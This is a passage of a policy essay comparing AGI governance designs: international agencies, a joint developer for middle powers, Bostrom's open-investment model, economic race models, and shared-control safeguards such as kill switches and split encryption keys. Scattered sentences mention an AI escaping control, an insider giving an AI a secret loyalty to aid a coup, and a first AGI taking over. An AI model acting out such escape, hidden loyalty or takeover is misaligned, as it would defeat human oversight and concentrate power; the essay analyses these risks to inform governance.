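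Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could weaken its position, because Britain will be asking others to accept rules it has not yet imposed on itself.

The United States is a bigger obstacle. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global governance of AI. The Delhi summit also paid more attention to spreading the technology than to safety. Later that year, the G7 discussed an American-led coalition to coordinate AI rules, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Such a coalition might move faster than the G20 but would leave out China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has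 191 members.

### The weakest and strongest versions against the four questions

In OpenAI's version, real authority would stay with the governments hosting the companies and data centres, because the agency would need their help to enforce anything. The Multi-Sovereign organisation would have its own means of enforcement. Its executive would hold most of the day-to-day power, but in a crisis countries with strong armed forces would have more influence than the voting rules give them.

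The planners of OpenAI's agency would have to choose a sensible threshold and reliable tests. They could correct many mistakes later, but not the approval of a model that escaped control. The Multi-Sovereign strategy needs much more to go right. Its organisation would have to control most, though not all, of the world's computing power for frontier AI. That could become harder, because China is expanding its own chip production and new methods could let developers spread training across many small sites. Moving the chips to a few places would make only the AI development that the organisation had found more legible, in Scott's sense.

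OpenAI's agency would shut out only developers that failed its tests, and small companies and open-source projects could ignore it. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would end independent frontier research, and its restrictions would gradually extend to universities and smaller companies as the threshold fell. They might still get computing time from the organisation, but it would decide which projects deserved it.

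Under OpenAI's plan, competing developers and national regulators could expose the agency's errors, and any country, including the most reckless, could freely leave by ceasing to cooperate. The Multi-Sovereign strategy gives members more formal checks, but the strongest of them involve destroying or disabling what the members have built together. A country that left would lose access to the organisation's AI, and if it kept advanced chips at home, the other members could switch them off or bomb them.

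## Two designs that leave other developers free to build

Two proposals from 2025 would give more countries a share in advanced AI without banning other developers' work, setting up an inspectorate or controlling chips. In one, countries other than the United States and China would jointly build their own frontier models. In the other, companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would own shares in those companies.

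### A joint developer for the "bridge powers"

The first proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. It is aimed at "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computing power but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. The 29 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Holger Hoos, who criticized the European Commission's smaller projects.

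They do not list the members. Most of the computing power they count on is European, but the signatories also include researchers from Canada and South Korea and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government.

Abecassis and colleagues think these countries have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces will fall behind.

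The June 2026 US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's best models made a cut-off look more likely. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the affected models for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

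The economic case for a joint project is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each pay for its own use of the model.

The project would have a few main sites, fewer than the number of member countries. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Member governments would oversee appointed leaders, who would be free to make decisions quickly. Other countries could join as research partners without full membership. The proposal has no voting formula or rule for leaving the project.

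Its main products would be general-purpose models that companies in member countries could adapt. Abecassis and colleagues see unmet demand for AI that hospitals, governments and other cautious customers can trust, and think countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to supply it. They would put much of the research effort into reliability and new algorithms, where having the most chips matters less. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

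Abecassis and colleagues use CERN as their model for sharing costs, and Airbus as evidence that several countries can together challenge an American industry. Neither is a close match. An airliner can stay in production for decades, which gives a newcomer time to catch up, but a leading AI model is out of date within a year. Abecassis and colleagues accept that an AI project would have to move much faster than these precedents.

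### Could the bridge powers keep up?

The blueprint's own cost projections look affordable for a group of rich countries:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Building the leading cluster in each of the four years would cost about $40 billion. But these prices are for single projects, and a leading company may carry out several a year. The projections also assume that past trends will continue, and Abecassis and colleagues cite other forecasts that are more than ten times as high.

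Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has estimated the cost of a whole programme. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he put it at about $500 billion over four years, rising by $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In October 2025 the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had the power of about 79,000 H100s, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, the project would need

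3,000,000 ÷ 79,000 ≈ 38

times as much computing power as those countries had.

Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That averages about $140 billion per company. Leicht's figure works out to $125 billion a year, so a determined coalition could roughly match one of these companies, but not all five combined.

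Governments have committed far less than this. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender for them only in July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money. The cluster planned for Japan's new national project would have about 27,500 chips. Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay its share, because nobody has explained who would buy the resulting model.

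The project would also depend on the United States, the country it was trying to become independent of, for chips and, at least at first, for AI to write its software. Washington could withhold both. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, also expects pressure over trade and security, and thinks only a committed bloc could hope to resist it. Brookings advises the members against threatening to use their own hold over the chip supply chain, but a coalition that followed this advice would have little to offer in return for American chips.

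Abecassis and colleagues reply, as CFG did, that DeepSeek came close to the best models for much less money, and so did the French company Mistral. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, though this figure includes people who left for California years ago and may not return. Bengio told The Logic that it would be a "huge mistake" to think it was too late to catch up.

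They add that the partnership need not lead the field. A project somewhat behind would still train experts, collect good data and give its members more weight in negotiations. But they also write that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness. A project that fell well behind would therefore fail at its main purpose.

These countries have other, cheaper ways of coping. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that they should compete at putting frontier AI to use, and could even lead in it. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends several import deals, backed by domestic models below the frontier. Near-frontier Chinese models are also available at very low cost. Abecassis and colleagues answer that licences can forbid military use, and that governments may stop companies from publishing their best models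 once these become dangerous enough.

For a country that mainly wants productive businesses, the cheaper approach is probably better. The joint project makes more sense as insurance against losing access to AI that is far better than anything on the open market. Leicht agrees that only a frontier model would give real security if that happened, but he doesn't expect the coalition to form.

### Shares in AGI

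Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience, would leave the work to companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes an arrangement with five elements:

- People and governments in many countries can buy shares in the companies that develop AGI.
- Laws, public promises and practical measures make it hard for any government to seize the companies.
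- The companies have stronger internal oversight than ordinary large firms, for instance through boards that meet more often.
- The host government, probably the United States, sets rules for responsible development or forms a partnership with the companies.
- Countries add international agreements as far as they want to and can.

Bostrom calls this basically the status quo, with improvements. He does not hold the view with great conviction, and wrote it up so that people could compare it with more radical plans. Like MacAskill's treaty, the design is meant to last only until superintelligence arrives.

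Bostrom's proposal has two versions. In the first, several companies compete, much as they do now. In the second, the government backs one company and might exempt it from antitrust law so that it can buy its rivals. The government could also restrict other developers' access to chips or refuse them licences. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions, but only the first leaves other developers free to build, because the second gives a monopoly to one company with foreign shareholders.

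### How many votes a share would buy

Bostrom would encourage even rival powers to invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. He hopes that a Chinese government with a stake in an American company would feel less need to race against the company or sabotage it, though he accepts that a stake would not be enough to make China give up its own projects today.

A large stake might bring very little influence, however. Bostrom suggests three classes of share with the same right to profits but different votes: 1 vote for class A, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. Anyone could buy class A. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, and class C might go to the founders and other key parties. Suppose a company issued a million class A shares and 1,001 class C shares. The votes would be

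1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 for class A, and 1,001 × 1,000 = 1,001,000 for class C.

The class C holders would control the company with 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes and profits to be widely spread. But founders who wanted to keep control could use the same structure, and his limit on national holdings would not stop them. He also mentions that the United States could use the right to buy class C shares in negotiations, for example to persuade other countries to restrict chip exports.

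Foreign governments would have some power apart from their shares. They could regulate AI products at home. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty.

The more obvious objection is that rich people can buy more shares. Bostrom replies with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If the United States nationalised AGI and divided control equally among its citizens, 4.2% of the world's people would have all of it, and the coefficient would be

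1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

By this measure open investment is slightly more equal than an American national project, but a joint project could easily be more equal than an American one too. By the same formula, a joint project whose members had 10% of the world's population would score 0.90, and one that included India would score much lower. Almost half of the world's wealth belongs to the richest 1% of people, who would also have most of the votes under open investment. Bostrom suggests that charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares for those who can't afford them, and expects taxes on the profits to spread the money further, though taxes would not spread the votes.

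### Bostrom's comparison with other models

Bostrom compares open investment with an American "Manhattan Project", a CERN and an Intelsat for AGI:

| | Who would own the project | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Easier to keep secret than an international project | Excludes 95.8% of humanity; concentrates power |
| CERN | Many governments | Fairer; other great powers might accept it | Slow; expensive for governments; hard to keep secret |
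| Intelsat | Many governments, by investment | More official; might spare members US tax | Slow to negotiate; governments must find the money |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders | Uses existing companies, law and private money | Favours the rich; tax goes mainly to the host country |

Algon (2025) estimates in *Open Global Investment* that countries could set up Bostrom's model in months but would need years for any of the others. This speed is its clearest advantage if AGI is close. Investors and AI companies would also resist it less, since nobody would nationalise the companies or build a public competitor to replace them. Some foreign governments have already invested in AI companies. For example, Singapore's two state investment funds anchored Anthropic's latest funding round, according to the newsletter Aroko.

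Bostrom adds that an AGI project modelled on CERN or Intelsat would not by itself stop other projects. It would need a worldwide ban on them to become a monopoly, and if governments were ever willing to agree to a ban, they might equally accept a single company open to investors, though he concedes that they might not. China would surely find it harder to close its own laboratories for a company under American law than for a body in which it had a vote as a state.

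### Could the government simply take the company?

Expropriation, a government's seizure of private property, is the main threat to a design that relies on ownership. A company close to AGI would be extremely valuable and important to national security. American arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across many politicians' districts. Bostrom notes that an AGI company would employ fewer people and might be blamed for destroying other people's jobs.

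Part of his answer is that influential shareholders, at home and abroad, would oppose a seizure because they would lose money. Companies could also keep some data centres, patents and model weights overseas, so that no government could take everything.

A further protection would let foreign countries switch off the American data centres. Each of *M* countries would regularly send a coded message, and the machines would run only while at least *N* messages arrived. If any *k* countries acting together should be able to stop them, then

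*N* = *M* − *k* + 1.

If there were nine countries and six had to agree to a shutdown, the data centres would need messages from at least four countries to keep running. They would stop if six countries withheld their messages, because only three would still be sending them. As with the Multi-Sovereign strategy's switch, whoever controlled the site might be able to disable this mechanism.

Bostrom relies most on American law. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. He gives the example of wartime agreements that promised Britain continued cooperation on atomic energy, which the United States ended by law in 1946, once the bomb worked. Private property has stronger protection, because the Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders can sue.

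But the amendment still lets the government take the property if it pays. Payment might not satisfy investors, as another of Bostrom's examples shows. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Similarly, a foreign government that had bought shares to influence AGI would not regain that influence if a court awarded it money years later.

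The government may not need to seize anything, either. The June 2026 order took no one's shares, but it applied to foreign nationals in general, so owning part of Anthropic was no protection. Bostrom had anticipated such restrictions and argues that foreign investors would at least share in the profits, unlike under a national project. American officials can also block foreign purchases of sensitive companies or limit the buyers' voting rights. His model would need the US government to give up some of these powers, but it has recently been using its powers over AI companies more.

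A reader pointed out that Chinese law protects investors much less. Bostrom answered that this makes open investment in China less likely but no less desirable. That is a significant concession, because the model's main attraction is that countries could adopt it quickly.

### What openness costs in safety

Neither design gives anyone the power to stop a reckless developer elsewhere. The bridge powers' partnership also faces the objection made against a CERN for AI, that a successful project would add another competitor to the race. If the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the partnership comes within three months of the leader, the leader can pause for only three months, instead of six, without being overtaken.

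Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. Good researchers are scarce and many dislike how companies develop AI, so a responsible public project might attract them and force companies to improve their practices. Companies might compete for some researchers by improving safety, but they can also offer higher pay and more computing power. The blueprint sets no condition under which the partnership would stop a training run, and members who joined for fear of falling behind would be reluctant to stop one.

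Bostrom acknowledges that competition between companies leaves less room for caution. His version with one company would restore some of that room but would shut the others out. In either version he sees two chances to stop a dangerous model, because both the company and the government would have to approve it, while a government project would have only one. The second veto helps if the company and the government have different interests, but both would have reasons to go ahead. The company would want the profits, and the government would want the tax revenue and the military advantage.

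Protecting investors could also make AI harder to control. The host government is supposed to be able to halt unsafe development, but in an emergency it couldn't reach model weights that a company keeps abroad to prevent a seizure. If AI improves very fast, ordinary regulation will be too slow, and Bostrom thinks officials may have to work inside the company. Foreign shareholders' votes would count for less as those officials took more control.

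Wei Dai, who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objects that the model rewards founders and investors for having made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that they acted under the existing rules and that governments should be slow to punish them afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on enormous gains, such as an extra 10% on income above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%.

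### Who decides, and who can leave

Member governments would have authority over the bridge powers' project, but nobody has written the voting rules that would determine how much each government has. Under open investment, executives, the holders of high-vote shares and the host government would make the main decisions. Ordinary shareholders would have little influence, as they do in other large companies.

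Of these proposals, Bostrom's would require planners to get the least right in advance, because companies, courts and stock markets already exist and governments could add rules as they learned more. The bridge powers, like the members of CFG's laboratory, would have to buy their chips early. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the data centres would still be useful if AI stopped improving, and their mix of many small experiments and a few large training runs would limit the damage from one bad research decision.

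Neither plan forbids anyone from building AGI, except for the version of Bostrom's plan with one company. But countries outside the partnership would have no say in its models, and people without savings would have no say in Bostrom's companies unless someone bought shares for them.

The best check on both designs is that outsiders could compete with them and expose their mistakes. As with CFG's laboratory, a country that left the partnership could build elsewhere, though it might lose its rights to the shared models. Shareholders have the easiest exit in any of these proposals because they can sell their shares in seconds, but selling ends their influence over the company and doesn't protect them from what it builds.

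## Is one project safer than several?

Proponents of MAGIC, Brundage's joint project and MacAskill's treaty want fewer organisations building AGI, because they expect rivals to take risks that a single project would avoid. Mathematical models by economists and philosophers mostly support the claim that races are dangerous, but give less support to the claim that a single project is the best solution.

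### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

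A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

The simplest case has two teams that don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Suppose both choose the same *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε × *se* ÷ µ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ 2. Neither team has a reason to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

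*se* ÷ µ = ½, so *s* = µ ÷ 2*e*.

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ ÷ 2*e*, or zero once µ reaches 2*e*. With more teams, *n* replaces the 2.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
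|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot (µ = 4) and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5, the risk then falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging groups to merge is usually the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

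The most surprising result of the 2013 model is that the race is safest when no one knows anyone's capability, which would count against an inspection agency that told each country how far the others had got. But the model assumes that even the smallest lead decides the race and that only the winner's carelessness matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) relaxes both assumptions. When small leads are less decisive, making everyone's capability public is safer than each rival knowing only its own, because rivals that find they are far apart compete less. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, which is a reason to worry about the number of projects as well as the leader.

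People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, whether or not they generally liked taking risks.

None of this shows how safe a monopoly would be. In the 2013 model, a team with no rivals gains nothing by giving up safety, so it would choose *s* = 1, which carries no risk by definition. Real developers can't choose complete safety, because nobody knows how to achieve it.

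### A merger or a speed limit?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a rule that sets the same pace for every company. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

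Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. With *N* companies, the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the period, must fall by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The companies' impatience counts *N* times over because each company considers only its own part of the danger. The rest of the formula is the attraction of the prize. With Gan's figures for three companies, the requirement is

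3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

A single company has no competitors and would bear all the danger itself, so its requirement would be only 0.25%. It would accept delays that three competing companies would reject.

| Arrangement | Months to complete the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
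| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 69 | 6% |

These percentages aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing companies is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

The model is more useful for comparing arrangements than for its exact numbers. Merging three companies into two still leaves a very dangerous race. A speed limit that binds every company has the same requirement for delay as a single company, 0.25%, so the model gives no safety reason to prefer a full merger. A merger might be easier to enforce, though, since any company under the limit could improve its chances by secretly going faster.

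Most of the benefit also depends on the monopoly waiting almost six years. If its nearest foreign rival were a year behind, it could not wait that long without losing its lead, so its position would be closer to the 12-month case. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, if every company raises the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster.

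If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no company could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. This openness is the opposite of MAGIC's secrecy. Gan accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the results.

Rivals may sometimes restrain themselves without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. In the model, the firms race if the danger is low, and may either race or slow down together if it is intermediate. If the danger is high enough, racing throughout is no longer a stable outcome. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

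*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same economists, compares rivals with a monopolist. The rivals take the technology at least as far as the monopolist would, but the monopolist also accepts some danger, continuing until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk of losing its business. That may be much too far for everyone else, because they would lose more than a business. Governments running a project should care more about the public than this monopolist does, but they would still want results.

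*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that adding firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Mergers can help in some circumstances, but so can other policies. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a public project designed to put safety first could lead private competitors to be more cautious. A European laboratory might have that effect, but only if it put safety before CFG's aim of making Europe competitive.

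The models differ on how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect other companies to slow down if the careful one makes a believable commitment. In Gan's model, when one of three companies adopts the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, still far above the 6% if all three follow the rule.

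### Five projects with a 5% risk each

The number of projects can matter even if nobody cuts corners. As an illustration, suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and any one disaster is fatal for everyone. Five projects together carry a risk of

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

Five projects that each carry an independent 5% risk have a combined risk of 22.6%, so a single project is safer unless its own risk is higher than that. If competition doubled each rival's risk to 10%, the combined risk would be 41%, and even a rather careless single project would be safer.

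But the total risk in this calculation depends on the number of attempts and the risk of each, whoever makes them. A single project that trained five successive models, each with an independent 5% risk, would also reach 22.6%. Merging the projects helps only if it leads to fewer attempts or makes each attempt safer.

Other projects might also catch or contain a failure. If they stopped half of all failures before they became fatal, the risk from five projects would fall to

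1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 11.9%.

Competing projects would have to stop about 80% of one another's failures to be as safe as a single project with a 5% risk and nobody to help it. That might be possible if the failure is a hidden flaw that a competitor's tests can find. It seems much less likely once a superintelligence has escaped or someone has released an engineered virus.

The projects' errors may not be independent either, because companies that use similar methods will probably make similar mistakes. Suppose 3 percentage points of each project's 5% risk come from a flaw that all five share. The total risk is then about 12.6%. If they share every flaw, the total is 5%, the same as for one project, and in that case a merger wouldn't reduce the danger unless it slowed the work down or improved it.

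Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely related. They also find that companies sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A monopoly would have no rival to learn from, so it would have to discover its mistakes itself.

### Complacency and the loss of alternatives

The calculation also assumes that a monopolist's risk stays at 5%. Finke notes that a global project would reduce the danger only indirectly, by making it possible to spend more on preparing for advanced AI. Its managers would still have to spend the money well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that an American project without enough caution or security could damage national security more than the present situation does.

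The Manhattan Project shows that a project can keep taking risks after its competitor has dropped out. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and though calculations showed this to be very improbable, the worry lasted until the first test in July 1945. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, attribute part of the project's hurry to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was obvious.

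The Space Shuttle program shows the danger of complacency. In the early 1980s the United States planned to launch almost all its government satellites on the Shuttle and phase out its older rockets. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the Shuttle's boosters advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential inquiry, found that some managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers' estimates were nearer 1 in 100.

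The engineers had the right information but no power to stop the Challenger launch. An outside competitor might not have persuaded NASA's managers either, but relying on one vehicle made the consequences worse. The Shuttle didn't fly again for 32 months, and the country had too few other rockets to replace it. The Air Force had started ordering some of its own rockets, over NASA's objections, so there was an alternative to expand.

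A competitor can also try a method that a large public project has rejected. The international Human Genome Project began in 1990 and expected to finish in 2005. In 1998 a new company, Celera, promised to finish within three years by using a faster technique that the public project had turned down. The public scientists sped up their work, and the two groups announced draft sequences together in June 2000, although Celera had also used the public project's data. This example supports both sides of the AI debate, because supporters of a monopoly fear that a rival will find a faster method and make everyone hurry.

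A single project can still pursue several approaches. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of making bomb material at once. It also had a small group working on implosion, an unusual bomb design that became essential in 1944, when the simpler design turned out not to work with plutonium. But the same managers would decide which approaches to fund, and nobody outside the project could try the ones they rejected. Even MAGIC's proponents concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

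The case for variety is strongest in research where a single success is enough. Suppose five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of producing a reliable way to control advanced AI. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

compared with 20% for a single approach. For training a dangerous model, where a single failure may be enough, the same arithmetic favours fewer attempts. This suggests having many groups study safety while strictly limiting who may train the most powerful models. The groups would need access to fairly capable models, however, and their work might also help people build more dangerous ones.

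### Power in the hands of one winner

A single AGI project could prevent a disaster and still leave a few people in control of everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses such a project as an example of how a remedy for one danger can worsen another, because it may reduce the pressure to cut corners but concentrate power among fewer people. Belfield argues that a government could use a national project to undermine democracy, while a company would be making decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee of sharing the benefits.

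Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with little confidence, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It considers only a merger of Western projects, which would leave China as a competitor.

It gives several reasons for thinking that a single project would be unusually powerful:

- Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to expose wrongdoing and a reason to do so.
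- Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best AI, so the rest of the world would be weaker compared with it.
- The project would probably work more closely with the US government. A president can't be equally close to five companies.
- Someone inside could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to one person, which might then help that person carry out a coup.

Forethought also thinks the safety benefits of a single project would be smaller than they look. Teams inside one project may still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers with a more reliable product. This last incentive works only if customers can tell which product is safer.

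A single project's effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might pool its own chips, try harder to steal model weights or blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it hard to slow down. The effect on security is unclear too, because one project has fewer systems to defend but is a more attractive target.

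This conclusion depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who finds Gan's 75% believable should be willing to accept a much greater risk of concentrated power to avoid a race.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the people in charge of the first AGI would decide whose instructions it followed. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, their project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

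If one project wins, competition beforehand affects only which one, so who controls the winner becomes more important. Forethought would prefer a group of democratic governments to a company or a single country. If one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A company is less likely to become a world government, because its own government could seize it first, but that seizure would create a hastily arranged national project.

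Forethought supports its preference for a coalition of democracies by counting the people each arrangement would represent. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. This is a good argument for making it the top priority to avoid dictatorship, but people count as represented in it however little influence they have. Under MacAskill's treaty, for instance, the United States could outvote the other members on most questions.

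The two notes are compatible, because *AGI and World Government* considers only what would be desirable if the first project might take over, and doesn't claim to settle whether an international project is best overall. They differ mainly on how likely it is that governments could prevent one project from gaining a large enough lead to take over. The 2024 note argues that governments could probably make the risk very low, for example by requiring the leader to sell access to models close to its best. The later note stresses that progress might be too fast and too concentrated to rule out a single winner. Competitors will still be a check on the leader after AGI arrives if its advantage stays modest, but not if it becomes overwhelming within months.

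An international project that left out a major power could provoke some of the same reactions as a national one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could cause a war or a loss of control over AI, and that the United States might not win it. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side might misjudge who is stronger. A government might also be quicker to attack in a crisis if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A merger meant to beat China could therefore help start a race.

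A last illustration shows how large the danger from concentrated power would have to be to outweigh the safety benefit. Suppose five projects have a 22.6% risk of disaster and no risk of producing a dictatorship. One project has a 5% risk of disaster, and if it avoids that, a probability *p* of leading to a permanent dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad, the two arrangements are equally dangerous when

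5% + 95% × *p* = 22.6%, so *p* ≈ 18.5%.

If a dictatorship is only half as bad as the disaster, the monopoly is the worse choice only when *p* is above about 37%. Five competing projects would also carry some risk of dictatorship, since one of them might win outright, which would further favour the monopoly. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and people disagree about how to compare the outcomes.

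Forethought argued in a 2024 note that how good or bad either arrangement is matters more than the number of projects. For example, several companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. That would preserve independent critics and alternative methods while limiting the most dangerous attempts. The central body would need enough power to refuse all the companies at once, and enough independence from them to use that power.

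## Checks inside a single project, and the right to leave

If one project builds AGI, no competitor can hold it back, so its own members and staff have to restrain it. MacAskill's treaty, with its nine founding countries, has the most detailed technical safeguards: divided model weights, kill switches, and data centres in several countries. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, so the safeguards would have to work against the US government, which would control the buildings, electricity and police there.

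### Unlocking the weights with six of nine founders

The simplest way to share control of the weights is to encrypt them and divide the key. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose first that two members must agree. A computer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key. If the key is 5 and the line is *y* = 5 + 3*x*, three members could each get one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. A member acting alone has only one point, and a line through it could have any slope, so every key remains possible.

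To require six founders out of nine, the computer uses a curve instead:

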